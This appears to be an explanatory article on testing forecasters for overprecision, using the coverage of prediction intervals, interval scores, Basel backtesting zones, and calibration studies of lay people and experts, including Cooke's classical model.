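# Coverage of prediction intervals as a test of overconfidence

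## How do you check whether someone's intervals are too narrow?

A prediction interval is a range that a forecaster says will contain an unknown quantity with a given probability, called the stated level. For example, a commuter might say there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's trip will take between 35 and 50 minutes. One trip cannot show whether 80% was the right number, since even a well-judged 80% interval should miss one time in five. After a hundred trips, each with its own interval, you can calculate the fraction of trip times that fell inside their intervals, which is called the coverage, or hit rate. A forecaster is calibrated if their coverage matches the stated level over the long run. Psychologists, epidemiologists and bank supervisors all use some version of this measure, though many of them call the interval a confidence interval or credible interval.

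Coverage well below the stated level means that the forecaster was too sure. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "overconfidence". A student who believes he got five of ten quiz questions right, when he got three, has overestimated his performance. A student who guesses that she came top, when half the class beat her, has ranked herself too high. Coverage tests for the third kind, overprecision, which is being too certain that one's estimate is close to the truth. People can think poorly of their own performance and still be too certain about it. Suppose that 100 students are each at least 90% sure of scoring below five on a ten-question quiz, and 20 of them score above five. If their certainty had been justified, we would expect no more than about 10 to do so.

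In much of the older research, people answer a two-choice question (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and then say how sure they are. Someone who is too sure overrates both their performance and the precision of their knowledge, so the data cannot separate the two errors. Asking for a 90% interval for the length of the Nile avoids this problem. Moore and Healy report that in studies that do this, the intervals contain the true value less than half the time.

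### Running the count

The analyst fixes the questions, the stated level and the rule for settling each answer, then records the intervals, waits for the outcomes and counts how many fall inside their intervals. The order matters because questions written afterwards from news reports can miss some outcomes, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains. A company that shut down in early 2025 is rarely in the news afterwards, so nobody thinks to ask about its third-quarter revenue, although a forecaster in 2024 could fairly have been asked (the answer is zero). Omissions like this can remove the surprises that would have fallen outside narrow intervals.

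Waiting for the answers matters most when the questions are about dates. If forecasters gave intervals in 2020 for when ten bridges would open, an analyst who counts only the bridges open by 2026 will leave out the badly delayed ones, and coverage will look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose answers can be checked on the day of the count, whatever they turn out to be. An analyst who cannot wait years can instead ask calibration questions, which come from an expert's own field and have answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

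Then comes the comparison with chance. If the forecaster is calibrated at stated level $p$ and the outcomes are independent, the number of hits in $n$ intervals follows the binomial distribution, like heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$:

$$P(k \text{ hits}) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The mean is $np$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$.

With ten 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster gets seven or fewer hits about 7% of the time. Seven hits is therefore some evidence of overconfidence but not proof, since three or four people in a group of fifty calibrated forecasters would do that badly by luck. The opposite error, passing an overconfident forecaster, is more common. A forecaster whose true coverage is 70%, and who therefore misses three times as often as claimed, still gets eight or more hits about 38% of the time. Fifty intervals give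 a much clearer answer. A calibrated forecaster would expect 45 hits with a standard deviation of 2.1, so a 70% hit rate, or 35 hits, is more than four standard deviations too low. The chance of 35 or fewer is below one in 10,000.

Bank regulation includes this check. A bank's risk model gives a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, which is a one-sided interval with a stated level of 99%. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* tabulates how often different cut-offs would reject accurate models or pass inaccurate ones over 250 trading days, assuming independence. Rejecting every model with five or more excess losses would reject 10.8% of accurate models and pass 12.8% of models whose true coverage is 97%. Raising the cut-off to seven would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but pass 37.5% of those with 97% coverage. Because no single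 cut-off keeps both errors low, the Committee uses three zones. Up to four excess losses raise little concern, five to nine mean the supervisor should seek more information before acting, and ten or more put the model in the red zone.

### What a passing score is worth

In the binomial check, you assume that the person is calibrated and reject that assumption only if it makes the number of intervals containing the true answer too unlikely. With few questions, almost no result is unlikely enough to reject calibration, so a failure to reject it may only mean that the test was short.

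*Exploring the Statistical Aspects of Expert Elicited Experiments* (Dharmarathne, 2020) describes a cruder practice, which skips the statistical test and compares the percentage of hits (intervals that contain the true value) directly with the stated confidence level. With ten 80% intervals, eight hits count as perfect calibration and six as 20% overconfidence. But a calibrated forecaster gets exactly eight hits only 30% of the time. An exact match also becomes less likely as the number of intervals grows. A calibrated forecaster giving 90% intervals has a 39% chance of exactly 9 hits in 10, an 18% chance of exactly 45 in 50, and a 13% chance of exactly 90 in 100.

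Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, propose an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The starting assumption is now that the forecaster is *not* calibrated. The analyst picks a tolerable margin, say five percentage points, so that for 90% intervals the hypotheses are

$$H_0: P \le 0.85 \ \text{ or } \ P \ge 0.95 \qquad\qquad H_1: 0.85 < P < 0.95$$

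where $P$ is the true coverage. The test declares calibration only when the count falls in a band that a forecaster at either edge of the margin would reach at most 5% of the time. That band is very narrow.

| Number of 90% intervals | Hits that establish calibration |
|---|---|
| 80 or fewer | none |
| 100 | 91 |
| 150 | 135 to 137 |
| 200 | 179 to 184 |
| 250 | 223 to 231 |

When a result falls on the edge of the band, the full version of the test decides by a random draw, which many analysts dislike. Even with 250 questions, a forecaster whose true coverage is exactly 90% would fall inside the band only about 60% of the time. Real exercises are more likely to ask 10 to 30 calibration questions.

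Thirteen questions can reveal gross overprecision, but they are far too few to certify that a forecaster is free of it. The data that Dharmarathne and colleagues reanalyse include two experts who forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef. One expert's 80% intervals caught 10 of 13 outcomes, or 77%. This expert did not pass the equivalence test, but the binomial check gives no evidence of overprecision either, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about half the time. The result is therefore inconclusive. The other expert's 90% intervals caught 5 of 13, or 38%, which would happen to a calibrated forecaster less than once in 100,000 tries.

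### How much too narrow?

To find how much too narrow the intervals are, you have to convert the shortfall in coverage into a difference in width. If the forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a 90% interval has to reach 1.645 standard deviations either side of the estimate, while an interval that catches 50% of outcomes reaches only 0.674. So 90% intervals that catch half the outcomes are about 41% as wide as they should be (0.674 / 1.645), and the forecaster would need to make them 2.4 times as wide. The other entries below are calculated the same way.

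| Observed coverage | Width of 80% intervals, as a share of the correct width | Width of 90% intervals, as a share of the correct width |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81% | 63% |
| 60% | 66% | 51% |
| 50% | 53% | 41% |
| 40% | 41% | 32% |
| 30% | 30% | 23% |

Assuming a normal distribution probably makes the correction too small, because large surprises may be more common than it allows ("fat tails"). Under one standard fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the 41% becomes 33%. The Basel Committee gives the same warning about its own conversion, in which a model with 98% coverage needs roughly 13% more width to reach 99% if outcomes are normal, and possibly more if they are not.

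The conversion also assumes that the intervals are centered correctly. If 90% intervals have the correct width but are all centered one standard deviation too low, they contain only 74% of outcomes. This looks like overprecision, but nearly all the misses are above the top of the interval. Shifting the intervals up would fix the coverage without the loss of information that widening them would cause.

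Counting the misses on each side usually shows whether intervals are too narrow or misplaced. Suppose a forecaster misses 15 times out of 50. If eight outcomes fall above the interval and seven below, the intervals are too narrow. If 14 fall above and one below, misplacement is the better explanation, since a fair coin would split 15 tosses at least that unevenly only about once in a thousand tries. This test requires intervals that leave equal probability on each side, so the analyst should ask for fractiles. A fractile is a value that the forecaster thinks the truth has a given chance of falling below, and the 10th and 90th fractiles bound an 80% interval.

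With more fractiles per question, the analyst can draw a histogram of where each outcome landed in its forecast. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain how to read it in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Calibrated forecasts produce a flat histogram, a U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. A pile at one end indicates bias, but this does not fully excuse the forecaster, because someone who might be wrong about the whole trend should have allowed for that when choosing the width.

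### Scoring the width as well

A forecaster can easily get perfect coverage with useless intervals. If a forecaster is asked for 90% intervals on the populations of ten cities, they can answer "between one person and a billion" for nine of them and give a range one person wide for the tenth. The first nine intervals will contain the true population and the tenth will almost certainly miss it, which gives exactly 90% coverage.

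The interval score closes this loophole by charging for width. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated level $1-\alpha$, and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\text{score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance by which } y \text{ misses the interval})$$

The distance is zero when the outcome falls inside the interval, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each unit of distance adds ten points. If the commuter's interval is 35 to 50 minutes and the trip takes 53, the score is 15 for the width plus 10 × 3 for the miss, or 45. A wider interval of 30 to 55 would have scored 25. Had the trip taken 42 minutes, the narrower interval would have scored 15 and the wider one 25.

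The factor $2/\alpha$ makes the score what statisticians call proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the top of an 80% interval by a minute always adds one penalty point, and it removes about ten whenever the trip runs longer than that. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a longer trip exceeds one in ten, so the best top is the 90th fractile. By the same argument, the best bottom is the 10th.

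Coverage and score can rank forecasters differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two statistical models that predicted US flu activity one week ahead during the 2016–17 season. One model's 80% intervals contained 88% of the season's weekly outcomes and the other's contained 100%, so the first was closer to its stated level. But their intervals were about equally wide on average, and the first model received larger penalties for its misses. On a weighted version of the score, which combines intervals at several levels, the second model scored 0.25 and the first 0.35, where lower is better.

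The score is in the units of the question, so a few questions with large numbers can dominate the total. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, written while building a training app with the Open Philanthropy Project, suggests taking logarithms for quantities that span orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States. Width then becomes $\log(u/l)$ and the choice of units stops mattering, but the method cannot handle quantities that might be zero or negative. Greenberg also found such scores hard on learners, because one terrible answer can wipe out a good record and a person who admits ignorance with an enormous interval receives an enormous penalty. The score also mixes knowledge with calibration, so an expert can beat a novice on it while being more overprecise, which is why it can supplement the coverage figure but not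 replace it.

### Outcomes that share a cause

All the binomial arithmetic above treats each outcome as a fresh toss of the coin. Roadworks that slow the commuter for a month can produce twenty misses with one explanation. If every pair of hit-or-miss results has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ results carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With fifty intervals and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five. The 35 hits that lay more than four standard deviations below expectation now lie only 1.4 below, and the case against the forecaster largely collapses.

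A large sample of forecasts can be misleading when many of them are about the same outcome. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from executives over ten years, and the 80% intervals contained the actual return 36% of the time. Executives who forecast the same return on the same date all faced a single outcome, so the number of separate outcomes is closer to the number of survey dates than to 13,300. The gap between 80% and 36% is still very large, but a binomial test on 13,300 forecasts would greatly overstate how certain we should be about it.

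A forecaster can also look better calibrated than they are when many outcomes share a cause. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that answers many questions about 2025 in September 2024, when a large share of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. A forecaster who treats one election result as certain and narrows every interval accordingly will do very well or very badly on the whole set, so a good record may reflect one lucky guess.

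*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists outcomes that are as uncorrelated as possible among the primary qualities of a question set. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, assumes independence in its significance tests. It acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in the differences between models, but suggests that the variety of its questions partly mitigates the problem. Even varied questions can have correlated outcomes, because an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly everything. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend several test periods, each with new forecast and resolution dates, so that any one election or pandemic can distort only one of them.

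## What have experiments found, and why are the intervals too narrow?

Much of the research on overprecision goes back to Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, written in 1969 and published in 1982. They asked people for fractiles of ten unknown quantities, such as total US egg production in 1965. About half of the true values should have fallen between the 25th and 75th fractiles, but only about 33% did, according to Block and Harper's *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991). Alpert and Raiffa then gave some participants extensive feedback on typical overconfident performance and implored them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" Coverage rose to 43%, which removed a bit more than half of the shortfall.

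A few misleading quantities among only ten could lower everybody's coverage, but later studies with other questions mostly found the same thing. Block and Harper's first experiment shows where the problem is worst. They asked 100 psychology students for 50% intervals on 12 quantities each. Half the students estimated things they had probably seen, like the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and the other half estimated things they had not, like the area of Singapore. Some students in each half read a warning that people are usually too confident about such estimates.

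| Coverage of 50% intervals, 12 quantities per student | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar quantities | 49% | 54% |
| Unfamiliar quantities | 29% | 38% |

The students were about right on familiar quantities. They widened their intervals for unfamiliar ones, with the top averaging about four times the bottom, compared with 1.8 times for familiar quantities. So they had some idea of how little they knew, but they didn't widen the intervals enough. The warning helped somewhat, but in a preliminary experiment, telling people about the effect without warning them against it made no difference.

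### The wording of the question

Coverage also depends on how the researcher asks for the interval. Soll and Klayman's *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004) compares two ways of getting an 80% interval. Some people gave a single range. Others answered two separate questions, giving one number that they thought had a 90% chance of being below the truth and another that they thought had a 90% chance of being above it. The two methods should produce the same interval. But the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern report in *The case for overconfidence is overstated* that the single ranges contained the true answer 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57%, both well below 80%. Soll and Klayman suggest that two questions make people search their memory twice, which brings up a wider range of evidence.

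People do much better when they judge an interval than when they produce one. In two experiments, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost disappeared when participants estimated the probability that a given interval contained the quantity. They used this finding to design a procedure in which a computer shows the judge an interval and asks how likely it is to contain the answer. The computer makes the next interval narrower if the judge's probability is above the target and wider if it is below, until the two match. The resulting intervals are less overprecise than the ones people write down directly, but the same people go back to narrow intervals when they next have to produce their own.

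### Noise or bias?

Random errors in interval width also lower coverage, so low coverage does not prove that people systematically make their intervals too narrow. Suppose a judge estimates historical dates with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 years. The correct 80% interval reaches 12.8 years either side of the estimate. If the judge's widths are right on average, but half of the intervals reach only 6.4 years either side and the other half reach 19.2, overall coverage is 71%. The short intervals contain 48% of the true dates, a loss of 32 points, while the long ones contain 95%, a gain of only 15. The loss exceeds the gain because the true date is more likely to fall in the years cut from the short intervals than in the years added to the long ones, which are further from the estimate.

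To separate noise from bias, Soll and Klayman compare the errors that people's intervals imply with the errors people actually make. If errors are normal, someone whose 80% interval reaches a distance $w$ either side of the estimate should expect to be off by about $0.62w$ on average. The judge above gives intervals that imply average errors of 4 years half the time and 12 years the other half, for a mean of 8. The judge's real average error is also 8 years. The ratio

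$$\frac{\text{average error implied by the intervals}}{\text{average error actually made}}$$

is therefore 1 for a judge who is only noisy, and it falls below 1 if the intervals are too narrow on average.

Noise explained part of the low coverage in Soll and Klayman's three experiments, but bias was the main cause. In some cases the intervals were only about 40% as wide as they needed to be. The effect varied a lot between subject areas, and in the second experiment the intervals were only slightly too narrow after allowing for noise. Noise alone would have to be very large to reduce coverage to around 39%. Even if the judge of historical dates gave a single year half the time and an interval twice the correct width the other half, coverage would still be 49%.

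### Anchoring on a best guess

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people start from a best guess and adjust too little in each direction. Someone estimating how many foreign cars Americans imported in 1968 might use population and car lifetimes to arrive at 900,000. For a 98% interval, they might then add and subtract a few hundred thousand, although any step of their reasoning could be badly wrong.

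There is good evidence for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a starting value. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed. When the wheel showed 10, the median estimate was 25%, and when it showed 65, the median was 45%. But this result concerns the estimate itself, and doesn't establish whether anchoring makes the interval around it too narrow.

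Block and Harper tested the anchoring explanation by having people write down a best guess before setting an interval, and overconfidence went down. If people already anchored on a silent best guess, writing it down should have changed nothing, or made the anchor more salient and the intervals even narrower. In a further experiment, they gave each participant's written guesses to a second person, who then set intervals for the same quantities. The people who made the guesses were less overconfident than those who received them, so the benefit seems to come from making the guess rather than from seeing a number. The second group's estimates did move towards the guesses they received, but people given an anchor were no more overconfident than people without one, so anchoring shifts intervals but is a poor explanation of why they are narrow.

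### Do people answer the question they were asked?

Another possibility is that people ignore the stated level. In five experiments, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005, *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*) found that interval width stays about the same over a wide range of requested confidence levels. This produces severe overconfidence for 90% intervals and much less for 50% intervals. If this pattern holds at even lower levels, people should look underconfident there. Dorst says that Don Moore, a leading researcher on overprecision, has heard of unpublished results in which 20% intervals are too wide.

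People also doubt their own intervals. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants sometimes put the chance that their 90% intervals were right at 50% or less. In another study, described by Dorst and Mandelkern, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated, on average, that six contained the truth. Coverage in such studies is typically 40–60%, so much of the gap between 90% and the observed coverage comes from people giving intervals that they don't themselves consider 90% likely to contain the truth. The rest comes from a smaller error, which is that people overestimate how often those intervals are right. Teigen and Jørgensen still found some of this error, since coverage was lower than even their participants' reduced estimates.

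Why would anyone give an interval they only half believe? Yaniv and Foster argued in 1995 that people trade accuracy against informativeness. An answer of "between one million and one billion" for the population of the United Kingdom is certainly true but tells the listener almost nothing, so people prefer a narrower answer that might be wrong. Dorst and Mandelkern develop this into a model in which a person picks the answer with the highest expected value, where

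$$\text{expected value} = P(\text{the answer is true}) \times J^{\,q}$$

Here $q$ is the fraction of the possible answers that the chosen answer rules out, and $J$ measures how much the person cares about being informative. Suppose that Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. If $J$ is 1, informativeness doesn't affect the score, and the best answer is "Joe, Don or Ron". If $J$ is 3, "Joe or Don" scores 1.15 and beats "Joe", which scores 0.94. When $J$ is above about 5.6, the best answer is "Joe", even though it is more likely to be false than true.

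The same trade-off makes intervals narrower. If a person's uncertainty is normal and well judged, and the possible answers span ten standard deviations of it, the best interval has 90% coverage when $J$ is about 3 and 84% when $J$ is 6. So a modest preference for informative answers is enough to produce some overprecision in a person whose beliefs are calibrated. Coverage of 50% requires a $J$ of nearly 600. That doesn't necessarily rule out the model, since Dorst and Mandelkern note that some natural guesses imply even larger values. For example, naming a favorite with a 50% chance in a field of 42 candidates can require a $J$ above 2,000. But if $J$ can vary this much between questions, the model can fit almost any level of coverage, so an independent measurement of $J$ would make it more convincing.

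The model predicts that intervals will have better coverage when people give each bound separately than when they give a single range. A range of "60 to 80 million" rules out more possibilities than "50 to 100 million", but a lower bound of "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million", so people who give only a lower bound have no reason to shade it. Soll and Klayman did find better coverage with separate bounds. But *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) reports an experiment in which 103 Pittsburgh residents gave 90% intervals for the high temperature a month later, and the intervals contained it 74% of the time in both formats. This is weak evidence against the model because the same people answered in both formats, and their first answer may have influenced their second.

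Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that narrow intervals need not be irrational. They cite estimates that people would have to widen their intuitive intervals by a factor of 5 to 17 to reach 90% coverage. If errors were normally distributed, someone whose 90% intervals catch half the outcomes would have to widen them by a factor of only 2.4. A guest who widened their interval as much as the estimates require would say they were coming to dinner "between 5 and 8", which would tell the host very little.

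Several readers objected that the researcher had asked for a specific probability, not a conversational answer. One agreed that people give something like 50% intervals in daily life, but argued that it is a mistake to give the same interval when someone explicitly asks for 90%. Dorst accepted that the two views are close, and he and Mandelkern also say that people misunderstand the question. They argue that a habit that serves people well in conversation can lead to errors in a laboratory, much as people who are told to name the color of printed ink can't help reading the word.

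Another reader argued that giving overly narrow intervals would be irrational if participants understood the task and their pay depended on calibration. Dorst responded that most studies don't reward honest intervals, and that people can earn a reward for overall coverage by giving useless ones. He was unsure whether a suitable reward exists, though the interval score is one. He agreed that his theory predicts better coverage under such a reward, and that failing to improve would be irrational, at least in that setting.

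A 90% interval that the forecaster considers only 60% likely to contain the true value will mislead anyone who relies on the stated 90%, whether or not it was rational to report it. Low coverage is good evidence that intervals are too narrow for their stated level, but weaker evidence of how confident the forecasters feel.

### Asking about the whole range

Haran and colleagues tried to fix the problem by dividing the full range of possible answers into bins and asking participants for the probability of each bin instead of an interval. The probabilities had to total 100%. To get a 90% interval, the researchers started with the most likely bin and added neighboring bins until the total reached 90%, using only part of the last bin where necessary. They expected this method to help because it makes people consider extreme values they might otherwise overlook.

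| What people estimated | Participants | Coverage of 90% intervals, one range | Coverage of 90% intervals, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh's high temperature in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Washington's high temperature in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which 16 US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The improvement is large in all three experiments, but the levels of coverage deserve less weight than the differences between methods. The Pittsburgh and Washington experiments had very few separate outcomes, with daily highs of 67°F to 73°F in the first and 31°F to 40°F in the second. The experiment on presidents is a better test because it had 16 separate outcomes spread over a century. In that experiment, the whole-range method doubled the average width of the intervals from 18 years to 36, but coverage was still 13 percentage points too low.

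In Pittsburgh, intervals from separate bounds were about as wide on average as those from the whole-range method (33°F against 32°F), but they contained 74% of outcomes compared with 88%. Their widths also varied almost twice as much from person to person. As with the judge of historical dates, a few very wide intervals raise the average width without making up for the many narrow ones, so some of the whole-range method's advantage probably comes from reducing noise in the widths.

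Some of it may also be an artifact. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, point out that someone who sees a row of empty bins may feel obliged to put a little probability in most of them, including ones they consider impossible. That would widen the interval without changing what the person believes. The Washington experiment partly supports this worry. Participants who saw twice as many bins put probability in about 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for the others. Their intervals were still narrower because the bins were smaller, so the width depended partly on how the researchers divided the scale.

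Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In one study, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Some then assigned probabilities to eight ranges of scores, some gave a 90% interval, and some did neither. Everyone then estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the result, and chose between a sure 20 cents and a bet on their prediction that could pay 40 cents. Hu and Simmons expected that assigning probabilities across the whole range would make people less confident. In ten preregistered experiments, it usually made them more confident and sometimes had no effect. The experiments had 11,157 participants in total, according to Hu and Simmons's 2021 poster *Does Providing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* Assigning the probabilities seems to have reinforced what people already believed.

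Hu and Simmons measured people's confidence in a best guess, while Haran and colleagues measured how often intervals contained the true value, so this finding does not contradict the coverage figures. An analyst who only wants better intervals can still use the whole-range method. But Hu and Simmons undermine the claim that the method trains people to think more broadly. Haran and colleagues had found that people gave wider ordinary intervals after using it (21 years on average, up from 16), and Hu and Simmons could not replicate this effect in a cleaner test.

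Even whole-range answers are too narrow when researchers check them against a large body of data. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, asked 594 people about quantities such as the commute of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Commutes differ, so even someone with the full census figures can only give a distribution. Someone without those figures might also be wrong about what a typical commute is, and should spread their probabilities more widely to allow for that. The researchers compared each person's answers with the real distribution, so the result doesn't depend on a few shared outcomes. They added up the probability people put on the bin they thought most likely, then on their top two bins, and so on. On average, these totals exceeded the true share of cases in those bins by about 10 percentage points.

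Informativeness is not a good explanation for these 10 points, because participants weren't choosing a range to report and a small bonus rewarded them for giving their true beliefs. Soll and colleagues think that people know roughly how much commutes, incomes or temperatures vary, and report that spread without widening it to account for their own ignorance. On a scale from 0 (equal probability for every bin) to 1 (all the probability in one bin), people's answers averaged 0.44, close to the real distributions' average of 0.40 but well above the 0.24 that their knowledge justified.

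Half of the participants also learned the median for each question, such as the median household income in the city. This made their answers more accurate, but they concentrated their probabilities about as much as the other participants did, at 0.43 with the median and 0.44 without. People who responded sensibly to their own uncertainty would have concentrated their probabilities more when they had the median. The informed group was less overconfident (about 8 points, compared with 11) only because it knew more.

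## Do experts give better intervals?

Knowing more about a subject doesn't by itself improve coverage, because coverage depends on how wide the intervals are relative to the forecaster's errors. Suppose a novice's 90% intervals contain 41% of the answers. If errors follow a normal distribution, an expert with errors half as large and intervals of the same width would have coverage of about 72%. But if the expert's intervals are also half as wide, coverage stays at 41%.

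In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) found something close to the second case. They asked 43 information technology (IT) professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego for 90% intervals on the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half were about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. This design prevents a general difference between the groups, such as age, from looking like an effect of expertise. The researchers told everyone to expect about four misses in 40.

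| Coverage of 90% intervals | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 questions about percentages | 44% | 41% |
| 20 questions about quantities | 43% | 36% |

On the percentage questions, the experts' intervals were better centered than the students' but narrower, and the small difference in coverage could easily be chance. On the quantity questions, the experts' intervals were again better centered but no narrower, so their coverage was higher. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the quantity result is the exception. The IT quantities averaged more than 27 billion, and students may have struggled to make their intervals wide enough at that scale. On both kinds of question, the experts' intervals still missed the true value more than five times as often as they should have.

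Another 136 students looked at the percentage questions and predicted coverage of 48% for novices and 75% for experts. They were roughly right about the novices and much too optimistic about the experts, although they correctly predicted that experts would give narrower and better-centered intervals. An expert will probably give a good estimate, but their range may be no more reliable than a novice's.

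### Auditing experts in their own field

The questions in that experiment weren't ones IT professionals answer in their work. A better test comes from formal expert elicitation, in which analysts who lack the data they need ask specialists for probabilities instead. Governments and companies have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and invasive species. In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, each expert also answers calibration questions, usually about ten. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain that these should not be almanac questions like the population of Venice, because experts do no better than other people on such questions and their answers don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

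The expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th fractiles for each question. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The analyst counts how many true values fall in each band and calculates

$$G = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the fraction of true values in band $i$, and $p_i$ is the fraction that should be there. An empty band adds nothing. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, $G$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The p-value is the chance of a $G$ at least as large as the one observed, and Cooke calls it the expert's statistical accuracy.

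For example, suppose expert B answers ten questions and the four bands contain 2, 3, 3 and 2 true values. Then $G = 20 \times (0.4 \ln 4 + 0.6 \ln \tfrac{2}{3}) = 6.2$, and the p-value is 0.10. The table compares B with two other experts.

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Coverage of 90% intervals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.68 |
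| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 0.003 |

Expert C has perfect coverage but a very low score, because all ten true values are below C's medians. A low score can therefore result from biased estimates rather than from intervals that are too narrow.

The score is also fairly lenient about narrow intervals. Expert B misses four times in ten but still passes at the usual threshold of 0.05, while the binomial check gives a p-value of 0.01 for the same misses. The results differ partly because the classical model's score also tests for bias, and partly because the chi-square approximation is poor with so few questions. An exact calculation for B gives 0.06. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that such differences are common.

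The results support him. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, in which about 320 experts each answered between 7 and 17 calibration questions. Only 87 experts (27%) scored above 0.05. If all the experts had been calibrated, we would expect roughly 16 to score below 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the data to 530 experts and 580 calibration questions in 49 studies, and about three-quarters of the experts still scored below 0.05.

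On ten questions, an unbiased expert scores below 0.005 only if four or fewer of their 90% intervals contain the true value. More than half of the experts in the 33 studies scored that low, so many of them probably had coverage of 40% or less, although bias like expert C's must account for some of the low scores.

Reputation is a poor guide to which experts will do well. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six expert panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched their years of experience and publication records, but not their performance.

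### Does it help to favor the experts who score well?

The classical model weights each expert by multiplying their p-value by an information score, which is higher for narrower intervals. Experts whose p-value is below a cut-off get no weight. P-values differ between experts by factors of thousands or more, while information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow intervals. The analyst then mixes the experts' probability distributions using these weights. In 13 of the 33 studies, a single expert received all the weight.

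Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 calibration questions. The best expert scored 0.45 and the worst scored less than one in 100 million. An equal mixture of all nine scored 0.04. The weighted mixture used only two of the experts and scored 0.93. The equal mixture's 90% intervals were on average 34% wider than the weighted mixture's.

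Weighting experts can help only if some are reliably better than others. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analyzed roughly 5,000 intervals at the 90% level from Cooke's earlier studies. They found significant differences between experts in the same study, which they took as support for weighting. But Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that these differences were smaller than the variation between questions and the random variation in outcomes, so selecting experts by their answers to calibration questions might help little.

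Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If experts differ only by luck, a panel's real average accuracy should exceed the 95th percentile of its shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did in 20. So the differences are real in many panels, but Lin and Wang could still be right that selecting experts by their answers gains little.

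Researchers also dispute whether the weights work on new questions. The Great Lakes scores favor the weighted mixture because the same 13 questions determined both the weights and the score. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so researchers calculate the weights from some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, review the early attempts, which held back one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that weighting beat equal mixing in 9 of 14 studies, but if the two methods were equally good, weighting would still win at least 9 about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40.

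Cooke objected that this procedure is biased against weighting. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight, and the analyst then uses the higher weight to predict the answer to that same question. Colson and Cooke instead calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Weighting had the higher combined score (accuracy times information) in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of the 49 studies in Cooke and colleagues' larger collection.

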